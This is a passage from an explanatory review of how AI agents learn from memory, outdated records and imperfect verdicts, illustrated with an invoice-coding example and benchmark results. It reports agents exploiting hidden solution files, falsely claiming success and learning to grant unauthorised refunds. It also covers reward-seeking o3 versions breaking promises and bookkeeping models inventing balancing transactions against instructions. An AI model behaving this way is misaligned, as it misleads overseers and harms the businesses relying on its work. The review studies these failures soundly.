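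Agents did worse when they kept more of the history. When Froger and colleagues let the software sessions grow to about 900,000 tokens without condensing them, all three models scored lower than they did on separate tasks, DeepSeek v4 Pro by 15.1 points. Keeping whole histories gave good results in Continual Learning Bench, but there the earlier tasks contained information the agent needed, and the streams were fairly short.

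To see whether training could help, Froger and colleagues trained a smaller model, Muse Glimmer-30B, with a method they call Seq-RL, in which it practised assistant tasks partway through long sessions. Each practice run began with about 100,000 tokens of the model's earlier work, in which it had failed roughly three quarters of the tasks. The model then did six more tasks, and its reward for each depended partly on how well it did on the later ones. None of the training involved software, so the results on SWE-Bench Pro show how well the training transferred to software tasks.

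| Training of Muse Glimmer-30B | Separate tasks | One long session |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.8% | 25.6% |
| Single tasks from a fresh start | 46.3% | 24.4% |
| Single tasks after a long history | 47.6% | 41.3% |
| Six tasks from a fresh start | 47.6% | 36.9% |
| Six tasks after a long history (Seq-RL) | 48.0% | 42.0% |

Most of the recovery came from training with a long and often faulty history. Adding the sequence of six tasks made little difference to accuracy but reduced the number of tokens the model used. In long sessions, the trained model also checked its work more often instead of treating its earlier work as correct, running software tests 2.7 times per task, compared with about 1.1 before training. Froger and colleagues tried this on only one model.

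Agents can also learn to cheat from their own history. In a pilot run with a faulty set-up, agents discovered on the early software tasks that hidden project files contained the official solutions, and by the third task they were solving everything. Agents that started each task afresh never did this, because each reset erased the discovery.

### Accurate verdicts

The results of *ContinualSkillBench* are more encouraging than those of most of these tests. It has five sets of 100 connected tasks, and doing them in sequence generally improved performance, though the gain varied widely between models. The tasks are arranged to get harder and to offer more chances to reuse earlier skills as they go on, which is rare in real work.

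Many of these benchmarks also make learning easier by giving accurate feedback. Continual-ARC never marks a wrong grid as right. In *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), a large test built on office files and simulated applications, agents must pass each level to unlock the next, so advancing confirms that their work met criteria written by people. *Earthborne Rangers* is a little less helpful, since players have to discover which achievements count, but it still enforces its rules correctly.

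An agent that does well on such tests can use good feedback. But an agent that trusts every verdict could score highly on Continual-ARC and then learn a careless reviewer's mistakes faster than a less capable agent would. Researchers could test this by reversing, say, one in ten verdicts in a stream like Continual-ARC's and measuring how much less the agent learns.

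## Records that were correct and became outdated

Until the end of June, the company in the running example books the cost of sending parcels to customers as postage. From 1 July, it books this cost under cost of sales. The agent's store holds fifty Northgate parcel bills coded to postage, which were correct when the agent saved them but now show the wrong account for new bills.

This is drift, and the safeguards that work against errors don't help with it. Careful reviewers approved all fifty records, so a filter would have kept them. Pooling doesn't help either, because the records agree with one another. A July parcel bill looks just like a June one, so a similarity search ranks the old bills as highly as before.

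### How far back to look

The agent could consult only its most recent records, but it would then have too few to average out random errors.

Suppose there are two possible accounts, a reviewer codes every bill, and 30 per cent of the reviewer's codings are wrong at random. The agent uses whichever account is more common among the last $r$ reviewed bills, and the rule changes once every 200 bills. After a change, the agent keeps using the old account until about half of its window is new. Let $p_r$ be the chance that the majority is wrong when all $r$ records follow the current rule. Between one change and the next, the expected number of mistakes is

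$$E(r) = \frac{r+1}{2} + (199-r)\,p_r$$

The first term is essentially the cost of catching up, and the second the cost of random errors.

| Bills consulted | Mistakes from catching up | Mistakes from random errors | Total per 200 bills |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 59 | 60 |
| 11 | 6 | 15 | 21 |
| 21 | 11 | 5 | 16 |
| 31 | 16 | 2 | 18 |
| 101 | 51 | 0 | 51 |

The best window is 21 bills. If the rule changed a fifth as often, once every 1,000 bills, the best window would be 37 bills, which is less than twice as long.

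A similar rule holds when the world changes gradually. Mazzetto and Upfal (2023), in *An Adaptive Algorithm for Learning with Unknown Distribution Drift*, describe the known result for yes-or-no questions. If $\nu$ measures how complex the candidate rules are, and $\Delta$ limits how much the data can change from one record to the next, the error from using $r$ records is at most about

$$\sqrt{\frac{\nu}{r}} + r\Delta$$

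The best window is then proportional to $(\nu/\Delta^2)^{1/3}$. Drift that is ten times slower allows a window about 4.6 times as long.

In practice nobody knows $\Delta$. Mazzetto and Upfal's method works without estimating it. The method starts with the latest record and repeatedly doubles the window, stopping when the last $2r$ records differ from the last $r$ by more than chance would explain. They prove that the error is within a constant factor of the best this kind of bound allows, apart from a very small extra term.

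These calculations assume that the records come from outside the agent. If nobody reviews the July bills, the agent codes them to postage and saves them with July dates. Its newest records then follow the old rule, so even a window that holds only the latest bill is out of date.

### Regret when the best choice changes

For a changing world, Besbes, Gur and Zeevi (2013), in *Non-stationary Stochastic Optimization*, measure regret against someone who knows the best choice at every moment, instead of against the best fixed choice. They limit the total amount of change with a *variation budget*, $V$. In *Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in a Multi-Armed-Bandit Problem with Non-stationary Rewards* (2014), they apply this to the bandit problem. If action $k$ has average reward $\mu_t^k$ at task $t$, the budget requires

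$$\sum_{t=1}^{T-1} \max_k \left|\mu_{t+1}^k - \mu_t^k\right| \leq V$$

If telephone calls to suppliers used to succeed 80 per cent of the time and now succeed 30 per cent of the time, that change uses up 0.5 of the budget. With $K$ actions and $T$ tasks, the lowest regret that any method can guarantee is of order

$$(KV)^{1/3}\,T^{2/3}$$

Without change, regret can be kept to order $\sqrt{T}$. Besbes and colleagues come within a logarithmic factor of the limit with change by regularly restarting a standard bandit algorithm from scratch. Under their formula, with three actions and a change budget of 1, the algorithm restarts about every 150 tasks in a run of 1,000 and about every 3,200 in a run of 100,000. Ignoring constants, regret per task is 0.14 in the shorter run and 0.03 in the longer one.

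This improvement depends on change slowing over time. If conditions change by another unit every 1,000 tasks, the regret per task stays at 0.14 however long the agent works. The restart interval also depends on $V$, which a company would have to guess.

### When old records are worse than none

An agent that keeps outdated records can do worse than one with no memory at all. In *TEPA*, Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) had an agent choose a tool for each of 160 tasks. The right choices stayed the same for 40 tasks, changed slightly for the next 40, were reversed for 40 more and then returned to what they had been. A simple program made the choices instead of a language model, so that versions of the agent differed only in their memory rule. Each version ran on 50 such sequences of tasks.

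| Memory rule | Success during the full reversal |
|---|---|
| No memory | 30.9% |
| Keep everything | 21.0% |
| Replace a record when a newer success arrives | 21.0% |
| Clear the memory after failures | 79.6% |
| Clear the memory at the true moment of change | 81.2% |
| Withdraw records that new results contradict (TEPA) | 95.0% |

Replacing old records with newer ones failed because this version saved only successes. After the reversal, the agent followed an old record and failed, so it saved nothing and the old record stayed. Saving only successes helped agents in *StreamBench*, but it can also keep an agent repeating an outdated practice.

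TEPA counts failures too. If results have supported a record $s$ times and contradicted it $f$ times, its score is

$$q = \frac{s+1}{s+f+2}$$

TEPA withdraws the record if $q$ falls below 0.3 after at least five results. By that test alone, a record with 20 successes would survive 48 contradictions. TEPA therefore also checks recent results separately, and withdraws the record if fewer than 34 per cent were successes. It archives withdrawn records and can restore them if new results support them.

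Keeping everything worked well when conditions changed only slightly, because most of the stored choices were still right. TEPA beat that rule by 74 percentage points during the reversal but by only 16.7 over the whole stream. Since the four phases were equally long, keeping everything must have beaten TEPA by about 2 points on average in the other three. Some of that advantage probably comes from the last phase, when the old choices became right again.

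Zhou and colleagues also give a condition under which keeping every record does harm. Let $\xi$ be the chance that the agent retrieves an outdated record, $\eta$ the chance that it then follows the record, and $b$ the increase in accuracy from its records that are still correct. The agent does worse with memory than without it if $\xi\eta > b$. If an agent retrieves outdated records on 30 per cent of tasks and follows them 80 per cent of the time, its correct records have to raise accuracy by more than 24 percentage points for memory to help.

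The results were nearly identical when the agent ran real software on real files. In a third test, on users' changing preferences, an agent that kept every record scored 13.8 per cent after a preference reversed, compared with 83.7 per cent for an agent with no memory. A version of TEPA that tests new records before using them scored 87.2 per cent after a reversal. Over the whole test, however, it did no better than an agent with no memory, so withdrawing records prevented harm but did not make memory useful in this case.

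These experiments favour TEPA because the program learns immediately and correctly whether each choice worked, and because each record is labelled with the exact type of task it concerns. When a fifth of those labels were wrong, TEPA's success rate during the reversal fell to 77.7 per cent, still far above the rate without memory.

Language models can keep following a record after it becomes outdated. In *Experience Rot*, six models used a calendar, a task list and a mail program whose rules changed without warning. For example, the calendar's participant field changed from "attendees" to "guests". Agents that had used the old name often wrote it again even when their current instructions listed the new one. The calendar accepted the request and saved an event without participants.

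In tests where the documentation didn't explain what a value meant, agents with no experience succeeded 63 per cent of the time. Up-to-date experience raised this to 100 per cent, and outdated experience cut it to 23 per cent. Agents with experience searched the documentation before acting in at most 6 per cent of runs. When the documentation was complete, they told the user the task was done in 347 of 348 failed runs. A memory system that relied on the agents' own reports would have saved those failures as successes.

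### Changing tasks and changing facts

Xiong and colleagues also tested deletion when they gave agents one group of tasks after another, using an answer key to judge results. On health records, deleting both rarely used cases and those with poor results worked better than deleting only those with poor results. On driving, an agent that deleted nothing did better than a comparison agent that used both deletion rules on mixed tasks.

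This is weak evidence about drift, because the right answer to each task never changed. If a company stops shipping parcels and starts buying advertising, the agent rarely retrieves the old parcel records because they don't resemble the new bills. But if the company still ships parcels and starts booking the bills to a different account, the agent constantly retrieves the old records because they are the closest matches. A rule that deletes rarely used records would remove the harmless records in the first case and keep the harmful ones in the second.

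Deleting records with poor results could work in both cases, but only if the judge knows the new rule. A judge who still follows June's policy would approve every entry coded as postage and score the outdated records highly.

### Newer records and expiry dates

Any fix for outdated records has to keep the ones that are still correct. July's new rule affects parcels but not electricity or legal fees, so an agent that wiped its whole memory would also have to relearn what it knew about electricity and legal fees. *Context2Agent Bench* (2026), a test built on company rules that change in stages, therefore groups tasks by whether their rule has changed, has stayed the same, or is entirely new.

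Giving more weight to recent records assumes that newer records are more accurate and that old rules don't come back. *Recall or Relearn?* (2026) tested the second assumption on artificial data streams, using a model that predicts from labelled examples in its prompt. When an earlier rule returned, the model scored between 17 and 51 per cent over the next five batches if its memory held only the latest examples, and at least 99 per cent if the old examples were restored. The model also recovered if its memory was cleared when the change was detected, so an archive is not the only solution. But relearning requires new labelled examples, which a company may get slowly.

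Weighting also depends on the model preferring the newer record when it sees both. In *When Retrieval Is Not Enough*, Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues (2026) gave two small models four numbered statements, including the current answer to a question, and told them that higher-numbered statements were newer. Both models answered all 74 questions correctly when the other three statements were irrelevant. When an outdated answer replaced one of those three, accuracy fell to 44.6 per cent for Qwen2.5-7B and 87.8 per cent for Qwen3-14B. The outdated answers often matched real-world facts while the current ones were invented, so the models' general knowledge may explain part of the drop. General knowledge wouldn't favour an outdated private coding rule over its replacement.

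Setting an expiry date means assuming that facts go out of date at a predictable rate. In GitHub's (2026) preview of memory for Copilot, its programming assistant, each memory expired after 28 days. The documentation for VS Code, a code editor that includes Copilot, describes a rule that deletes facts only after 28 days without use. Neither rule fits the invoice example well. The first could leave June's records in use for most of July, yet if a supplier bills quarterly, it would delete every record of that supplier before the next bill came. The second might never remove the Northgate records, because the agent uses them all the time.

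*ERRAND* (Wu, Ding and Huang, 2026) tested a policy that trusted records less as they aged. The policy's performance collapsed when the actual changes no longer followed a schedule, while a method that rechecked selected records held steady.

### Waiting for a contradiction

TEPA replaces records when new evidence contradicts them. This method doesn't assume when a record will become outdated, but it does nothing until evidence of the change arrives. A calendar event without participants will eventually cause a complaint, but a parcel booked to postage after 1 July may go unnoticed until the audit. Tests of memory can leave out this difficulty by telling agents what has changed, as an earlier test called WK-Drift did, according to *When Nothing Announces the Change* (2026). The paper's own test, StaleWorld, changes agents' databases without telling them.

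The method works best when someone states the new fact explicitly. On a test where this happened, Zhou and colleagues found that simply overwriting the old fact scored 89 per cent, the same as TEPA, while keeping everything scored 58 per cent.

Implied contradictions are harder to use than explicit ones. For example, an email with the line "delivery to customers is now part of cost of sales" contradicts fifty records without mentioning Northgate. *STALE* (2026) tested models on 400 implied conflicts. Models sometimes identified a memory as outdated but acted on it anyway, and they were easily misled by questions worded as if the outdated fact were still true. They had particular trouble when one change made several other memories outdated.

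Recent models also have difficulty detecting a change from their own results. In *AdaExploreBench* (2026), accuracy dropped as soon as the hidden rules changed, and no model fully recovered. Gemini 3.8 Flash recognised the change most often, at 64 per cent, followed by GPT-6 Sol at 48 per cent. Models generally recognised more changes if they retested their old beliefs more often, but retesting didn't guarantee that they would recognise a change.

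### Rechecking before use

An agent can also check a record before relying on it. This works even if the agent hasn't been told about the change, but it requires current information that is available and easy to look up. Copilot does this, according to an engineering article by GitHub (2026). Each memory cites the lines of code that support it, and the agent reads those lines before using the memory. If they contradict it, the agent is supposed to save a corrected version. When GitHub planted false memories, the agents found the contradictions and corrected the memories in every test. In a trial with real users, developers accepted 90 per cent of the coding agent's proposed changes with memory and 83 per cent without. That comparison measures the whole memory system, so it doesn't show how much the checking contributed.

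Checking everything can take up most of an agent's steps when each check uses an action. In the simulated world of *ERRAND*, an agent that never checked its 26 stored items succeeded on 85.8 per cent of the steps that relied on them while they were still true, and on 6.3 per cent once they were outdated. An agent that rechecked without restraint used 70.7 per cent of its steps for checking.

Wu and colleagues instead estimate what each check is worth. Let $q$ be the chance that a record is outdated, $\ell$ the loss from following it if it is, and $g$ the benefit lost by ignoring it if it is still good. The value of checking is

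$$\min\{q\ell,\ (1-q)g\}$$

Suppose a miscoded bill costs £20 to fix, and coding a bill without a precedent costs £5 of a clerk's time. A check is worth 40p if the chance that the record is outdated is 2 per cent, £4 if it is 20 per cent, and 50p if it is 90 per cent, since at that point the agent might as well ignore the record. The full method also takes into account how often the agent uses each record and how long the answer will stay valid. An agent using the full method spent 11 per cent of its steps on checks when it had no limit, and even with a limit it outperformed the agent that checked without restraint.

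Language models don't choose well on their own which records to check. In *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked* (2026), agents inherited another agent's notes and could verify only a few of them. Most of the sixteen models tested obeyed an outdated restriction without checking it. The models did much better when they had two checks and were told to start with notes that restricted what they could do, but the outdated note in this test was always of that kind.

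*Experience Rot* found that telling agents about an update barely helped. Having them inspect the result after acting helped, but more than doubled the number of calls to the model. For invoices, an agent that inspected its result would find nothing wrong, because the ledger would show the parcel under postage, as the agent intended. The agent would have to check the company's written coding policy instead, which only works if someone updated the policy on 1 July.

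## How accurately agents' past actions are judged

Filtering records, deleting harmful ones and noticing that a rule has changed all depend on judgements of the agent's past actions. The agent usually loses a good example when a judge rejects a right action, and it gets a bad example to copy when the judge accepts a wrong one. The *false-acceptance rate* is the share of wrong actions that the judge accepts. The number of wrong records that get through also depends on how often the agent errs, so *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) multiplies the false-acceptance rate by the agent's error rate. If an agent miscodes 20 per cent of invoices and its reviewer accepts 30 per cent of those, 6 wrong records enter memory for every 100 invoices.

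Verdicts come from five main sources, which differ in coverage, speed and cost as well as accuracy.

| Source of verdicts | Actions covered | Delay | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests and reconciliations | Those for which someone has written a check | Seconds to a month | High to set up, low to run |
| Real outcomes | Those with a visible consequence | Days to months | The losses from the mistakes |
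| Human corrections | Those that someone reviews | Minutes to weeks | Staff time for each case |
| Another model | Nearly all | Seconds | Thousands of tokens per case |
| The agent itself | Nearly all | None | Almost nothing |

### Tests and reconciliations

A reconciliation compares two records of the same thing, such as the ledger and the bank statement. If the agent enters Northgate's £240 bill as £420, the two won't match at the end of the month. They will still match if it wrongly enters the £240 under postage, because the bank statement doesn't show ledger accounts.

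Other automatic checks have the same limitation. *trajectory-judge* (2026) tested a checker with eight rules on agent runs containing six types of fault. The checker caught every fault of four types and none of the other two. A rule written afterwards caught all 50 cases in which the agent had used the wrong tool, but also flagged 27 of 47 runs that the original rules had passed.

Good tests rarely miss a failure in what they cover. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) compared the built-in checks of one set of phone tasks with human verdicts. The paper's figures imply that the checks accepted 1 of 127 failed runs and rejected 10 of 78 successful ones.

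Tests for web tasks did worse when *AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) compared them with expert verdicts. Experts judged about 16 per cent of the runs that passed to be failures, and the tests rejected 44 per cent of the runs that experts judged successful. In one case, the correct answer was "Acadia National Park", and the test rejected a full sentence that contained it. Such tests can also be hard for a company to reproduce, because they often inspect parts of a system that its own checker may not be allowed to see.

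### Outcomes that arrive late

When someone pays by card, a fraud-detection system has well under a second to approve or decline the payment. If the payment was fraudulent, the cardholder may notice it on a statement and dispute it, and the bank then takes the money back from the shop. This reversal, called a *chargeback*, can come weeks or months after the payment. Until then, the payment looks genuine in the records.

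Suppose 10,000 payments in March include 100 frauds, and 30 of these have led to chargebacks by the end of the month. A system that retrains on 1 April and counts every undisputed payment as genuine will learn from 70 frauds labelled as genuine. These make up only 0.7 per cent of its records but 70 per cent of the frauds, and they probably include most cases of any new kind of fraud that began in late March.

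Most of the chargebacks would arrive within four months, but by then the fraudsters may have changed their methods. The system can correct its fraud count sooner. If 30 per cent of chargebacks usually arrive in the first month, then 30 chargebacks in that month suggest about 100 frauds, although this doesn't show which of the other payments were fraudulent. Even after a long wait, some payments will be mislabelled, because some cardholders never notice a fraud and others dispute purchases they made.

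### Human reviewers

A human correction is more useful than a yes or no because it also supplies the right answer. But people sometimes disagree about whether an agent succeeded, even when they have time to study what it did. Pairs of annotators gave the same verdict on 89.3 per cent of runs in a subset of AgentRewardBench, and on 88.4 per cent in the phone study.

People also miss failures. Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, had annotators judge 106 web runs, then showed them an automatic verifier's verdict and reasoning. The annotators changed 16.6 per cent of their verdicts, nearly always from success to failure. Some may have deferred to a confident explanation, but they had probably overlooked real mistakes. In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026), two annotators each looked for the mistake in 30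 failed runs. One found no mistake in 11 of the runs, and the other found none in 7. A clerk with a queue of invoices to check would presumably miss more than these annotators did.

### Model judges

AgentRewardBench was an early large test of whether a model could replace the expert. Lù and colleagues compared the verdicts of 12 model judges with those of experts on 1,302 runs by web agents. For every judge, at least 30 per cent of the runs it judged successful were failures. The judges tended to accept the agent's account of its own work. One agent had to buy a box of cereal but stopped after putting it in the basket, and a judge wrote that it had bought the cereal.

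Studies from 2026 give false-acceptance rates, or enough figures to calculate them. Ranges in the table cover two sets of tasks.

| Judge | Wrong runs accepted | Right runs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| *Web tasks (Rosset and colleagues)* | | |
| WebVoyager's judge, with GPT-4o | 45–60% | 12–24% |
| WebVoyager's judge, with GPT-5.2 | 10–28% | 18–44% |
| WebJudge, with o4-mini | 22–40% | 12–33% |
| WebJudge, with GPT-5.2 | 7–26% | 29–57% |
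| Universal Verifier, with GPT-5.2 | 1–8% | 31–32% |
| *Phone tasks (Wang and colleagues)* | | |
| Most accurate of 30 judges | 15% | 4% |
| Most lenient | 40% | 2% |
| Strictest | 6% | 36% |

Giving the older web judges a newer model made them accept fewer failed runs but reject more successful ones. The Universal Verifier, built by Rosset and colleagues, writes a list of criteria before it sees the run, then picks the screenshots most relevant to each criterion. It accepted 1 per cent of the failures in a set of 140 runs, but its developers had also used those runs to improve it. A fairer estimate is the 8 per cent of failures it accepted among runs labelled by outside annotators. It also rejected almost a third of the successes.

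Developers can, to some extent, reduce one of these errors by accepting more of the other. In the phone study, Wang and colleagues combined six judging methods that used the same model. By their figures, accepting a run when at least three methods approved it let through about 12 per cent of failures and rejected 7 per cent of successes. Requiring five approvals changed these rates to about 4 and 33 per cent. None of the purpose-built methods was significantly more accurate than a simple judge that read up to 48 screenshots in one call, although some used six times its roughly 3,500 tokens per run.

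The judge's accuracy also seemed to matter when its verdicts were used to train an agent. Wang and colleagues trained the same small model on phone tasks with four sources of reward. The model reached a success rate of 54.6 per cent with the built-in tests, 45.4 per cent with the best model judge and 39.9 per cent with the most lenient one.

Judges can do better by looking for evidence outside the agent's account. A log may show that an agent edited a document, but a judge has to open the saved file to check whether the edit survived. In *VeriCUA*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) built a judge that can open files and query databases after a run, and can decline to give a verdict. It mistook 8 per cent of failures for successes on phone tasks and 14 per cent on desktop tasks, compared with 15 and 28 per cent for a judge that used the same model but saw only what it was given. It gave verdicts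 on about four fifths of the runs. The rest could be left out of an agent's memory or sent to a person.

Even with a similar judge, the quality of the stored records depends on how often the agent succeeds. Sun and colleagues' simpler judge accepted 28 per cent of failures on desktop tasks and 25 per cent on tasks with scientific software. But failures made up 32 per cent of the desktop runs it accepted and 57 per cent of the scientific ones, because the agent had succeeded on about 44 per cent of the desktop tasks and only 24 per cent of the scientific ones, leaving many more failures for the judge to accept by mistake. A company that relies on a model judge will therefore store the least reliable records for the kinds of work at which its agent fails most often.

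The newest models may be too strict. In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, judges based on GPT-6 found a mistake in 46 of 47 failed runs, but also in 8 of 10 successful ones. One human annotator flagged none of those ten, and the other flagged one. Ten runs is a small sample, but a judge this strict would leave an agent with very few precedents.

### The agent as its own judge

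An agent usually ends a task by saying whether it succeeded, and the simplest memory systems record that statement as the outcome. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) checked such statements against the databases of simulated customer-service desks. In one case, an airline agent told a customer that it had processed a $686 refund, but the database had no record of one.

When agents failed at the airline and retail desks, they claimed success 45 to 48 per cent of the time. The rate ranged from 13 per cent for GPT-5.2 to 79 per cent for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, which often reasoned about why an action should have worked without checking that it had. At a telecoms desk, where the simulated customer could check the result independently, the rate was 3 per cent. This is encouraging for companies whose customers notice mistakes, but one such desk isn't enough evidence that the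 checking caused the difference.

Advani then used five other models to look for the false claims. If a company reviewed the 10 per cent of runs that the best of these models rated most suspicious, it would find 13 per cent of the false claims, hardly more than if it picked runs at random. A small program that used word statistics would find 72 per cent, although half of its alarms would be false. The program has to learn from labelled examples, and it did much worse when trained on one desk and used on another. The five models were older than some of the judges in the web and phone studies, and they had the harder task of telling real successes from failures that an agent had described as successes.

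A second model may make the same mistakes as the first. Asadolahi, Amini and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Reward Inflation in Self-Improving LLM Agents*, express this with two errors. If $r_i$ is the agent's own score for record $i$, $V_i$ another judge's score and $U_i$ the record's true value, the errors are

$$b_i = r_i - U_i, \qquad \nu_i = V_i - U_i$$

The second score is most useful when $\nu_i$ isn't correlated with $b_i$. If both judges give 0.9 to a wrong record whose true value is 0, comparing their scores won't expose the error. More capable models judged the records more accurately overall, but they still tended to overrate the same records the agent did.

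Asadolahi and colleagues tested the effect on an agent that wrote database queries. It answered 52.4 per cent of questions correctly without memory and 54.0 per cent with records it had graded itself. Accuracy rose to 56.9 per cent when a separate signal, which did not use the true answers, lowered the scores of overrated records. Self-graded memory therefore helped in this test, but much less than memory with adjusted scores. In the Northgate bill example, a judge that read the delivery note would help more than one that reread the invoice.

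### Accurate verdicts about the wrong thing

A verdict can be correct without covering the part of the action that matters. A manager who approves the Northgate bill may mean only that the company owes £240, while the agent records that postage was the right account. Advani cites research by Cao, Driouich and Thomas, which found that 27 to 78 per cent of the successes reported by a customer service benchmark involved breaches of procedure, such as skipping a required policy check. An agent that saved those runs as good examples could learn to repeat the breaches.

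Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, showed how customer ratings can mislead an agent in this way. They simulated 100 rounds of customer service by an agent that stored its past cases and their ratings. Every ten rounds, they tested it on ten requests. Its behaviour was stable until round 60, when it suddenly got much worse. Between rounds 50 and 60, it had received a high rating after granting an unreasonable refund request, and had then begun to associate refunds with high ratings. The rating was accurate in that the customer was pleased, but it didn't measure whether the company should have paid.

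For a larger test, Shao and colleagues wrote 40 sets of past cases by hand, covering sales, service, medicine and finance. In each set, a shortcut had received good feedback. In one medical case, an agent whose memory favoured reassurance told a gunshot victim to breathe deeply. Leading models of the time, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, followed the shortcut against the interests of the user or the company in more than 60 per cent of cases. They never did so without the memories. The researchers designed the histories to reward shortcuts, so the result shows how easily agents follow such feedback but does not measure how often it occurs in real histories. Telling the agents to treat memories as references and decide independently reduced the average rate from 71.8 to 51.4 per cent.

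*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), a follow-up with 11 models, let agents fill their own memories with successful cases. Harmful behaviour, including unauthorised refunds, again increased sharply, although the study relied on a single model to judge harm.

Memories of ordinary successes can also make an agent less cautious. Shao and colleagues had a coding agent summarise strategies from three rounds of fixing software bugs. With those strategies in its prompt, the agent refused 54.4 per cent of requests for harmful code, down from 99.4 per cent without them. The bug fixes were judged only on whether the code worked.

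A model trained on verdicts about its actions may learn to pursue favorable verdicts for their own sake. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, 2026) studied versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of reinforcement learning, before any safety training. They trained two copies of each version on invented documents. One copy learned that the automatic grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, and the other learned the reverse. Both then did coding tasks that they could finish only by breaking an explicit promise.

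A late version broke the promise 87 per cent of the time when it believed that the grader rewarded finishing, and 9 per cent of the time when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40 and 24 per cent, so beliefs about the grader had a much larger effect after more training. In a separate experiment, training another model to cheat on tests also made it more sensitive to what it believed the grader rewarded.

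These versions of o3 lacked the safety training of a released model, and the experiments didn't involve bookkeeping. Still, the results suggest that an agent retrained on its reviewers' approvals could learn to seek approval, as well as learning the reviewers' mistakes.

### Testing rules against the record

An agent can check some of its beliefs without a judge if it keeps a complete log and writes its rules as runnable code. *Tracing the Thoughts of a Coding Agent Playing ARC-AGI-3* (Wu, Passenger and Song, 2026) studied an agent that learned puzzle games this way. The games come without instructions, so the agent had to work out what each action did. It wrote its theories as short programs and ran them against a log of every earlier action and the resulting screen. A theory was wrong if its program predicted a different screen from the one in the log. In its best run, the agent cleared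 all 183 levels.

An earlier version of the agent kept its memory as prose and condensed 2,416 entries into 106. It guessed from a bar on the screen that the number of moves was limited, filed this guess under "CONFIRMED MECHANICS", and from then on treated it as a fact. The guess had not been confirmed, and because the memory was prose, it could not be run against the log to check it.

The later agent still kept some written notes, and these accumulated contradictions. In one game, it correctly described the size of the player's piece, then mistakenly replaced that description with a wrong one. Eighty actions later, it restored the original description. The false version stayed in the notes, but the agent could check the log to decide which description was right.

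Replaying past actions can't reveal that a rule is about to change. In another game, the direction of a control reversed between levels. A program with the old direction built in matched the whole log but failed on the next level. Two runs solved this by making the direction a setting that the agent had to choose each time, so on the following level it tried both and found the right one within a few actions. A run that only corrected the stored value repeated the mistake when the direction changed back.

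Other researchers test lessons before storing them. *From Reflection to Co-Evolution* (2026) describes an agent that returns to the decision a lesson came from and makes it again, with and without the lesson. Most lessons barely changed the agent's choice, and some made a bad action more likely. *When Should Agents Remember?* (2026) adds tests on other tasks, because a lesson that helps with one task may lead to an unsafe shortcut or damage an existing skill.

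All these tests need a trustworthy history, but outsiders can plant false records in an agent's memory, and the agent's own records can contain mistakes. For example, a company could test the rule "code Northgate to postage" against last year's audited bills and would find the error at the first trade-fair delivery. Testing the rule against the agent's own unreviewed codings would miss the error, because they contain the same mistake.

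## Bookkeeping and simulated businesses

In bookkeeping, an agent works from its own earlier decisions even if its developers gave it no memory. The bank balance it records at the end of March is the opening balance for April, and its March entries are the closest guide to how it should record April's transactions.

### Closing a real company's books

AccountingBench, published in July 2025 by the New York research team Penrose, tested models in this situation by having them *close the books* of a real subscription-software company month after month. This means recording the month's activity and then checking the balances against outside documents such as bank statements. According to Penrose's announcement on the forum Hacker News, copied on frontpage, the data covered a year and came from the company's systems for customer payments, company cards, payroll and banking.

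Members of the team said in a longer discussion, also copied on frontpage, that they gave each model the company's list of accounts, eight months of earlier entries and clean opening balances. The model could query the data, write and run Python programs, and save those programs as tools. The team cleared its context every month but let it look up past decisions and comments. They also told it to follow the patterns of earlier months and explain any departure from them. The ledger therefore worked as a memory of past cases, in which a growing share of the entries were the model's rather than the company's.

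Public Accountant's *The experiment that suggests AI accountants won’t replace you (yet)* (2025) quotes Penrose's finding that, after the first month, the strongest models' balances were typically within 1 per cent of those calculated by certified accountants. Later they were more than 15 per cent out, or about half a million dollars. Claude 4 and Grok 4 stayed close to the accountants for the first few months before getting worse. The chart of results slightly overstates the models' accuracy, because Penrose ran each experiment three times and showed the run with the highest final accuracy.

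The team thinks the first month went well because the models started with good precedents and correct balances. In later months, a model might find that the ledger's opening bank balance differed from the bank statement by more than $100,000. It could fetch the relevant records but couldn't make sense of them. It then either did nothing or entered the new transactions without removing duplicates, which made the next month's opening balance worse. The team cleared the context every month, so overlong conversations can't fully explain the decline.

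A growing discrepancy doesn't by itself show that a model's work is getting worse. A model that lost track of $50,000 every month and never found it would be off by $500,000 after ten months, even if its monthly performance stayed the same. The team's account suggests that the models' work did get worse, but later months also had more data to process. To separate these effects, researchers could have a model close each month twice, once from its own books and once from books an accountant had corrected. The difference between the two results would measure the effect of its earlier mistakes.

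Some errors don't affect the bank balance. Claude recorded a bill from Vercel, a web-hosting company, as a software subscription, although the company counted hosting as a cost of sales and earlier entries showed this. A model searching the ledger for precedents the following month would then find both treatments. The error would also remain in the year's totals. Profit would be correct, because both accounts are expenses, but the company would appear to have spent less on delivering its product than it did.

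### Making the accounts agree

At the end of each month, the models had to reconcile the ledger with the bank statement and explain any difference. Small differences are normal. For example, a customer payment may be in the ledger a few days before the money reaches the bank.

Suppose the ledger shows $206,000 and the bank statement shows $200,000. Payments that have not yet cleared explain $4,000 of the difference, and the other $2,000 comes from a sale that the model recorded twice. The model should delete the duplicate, but it can also make the figures agree by inventing a $2,000 expense. The ledger's bank balance and profit are then correct, but revenue and costs are each $2,000 too high. The ledger now contains two false entries instead of one, and a later search for precedents may return either of them.

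Penrose found models inventing transactions or using unrelated ones to pass the check. After struggling with plus and minus signs, one wrote, "Let me just find a historical transaction that would make up the difference". The team added explicit instructions against this, which reduced it at first, but the models eventually ignored them. Human bookkeepers also sometimes enter a balancing figure, called a plug, but a reviewer can investigate one that is labelled as a plug.

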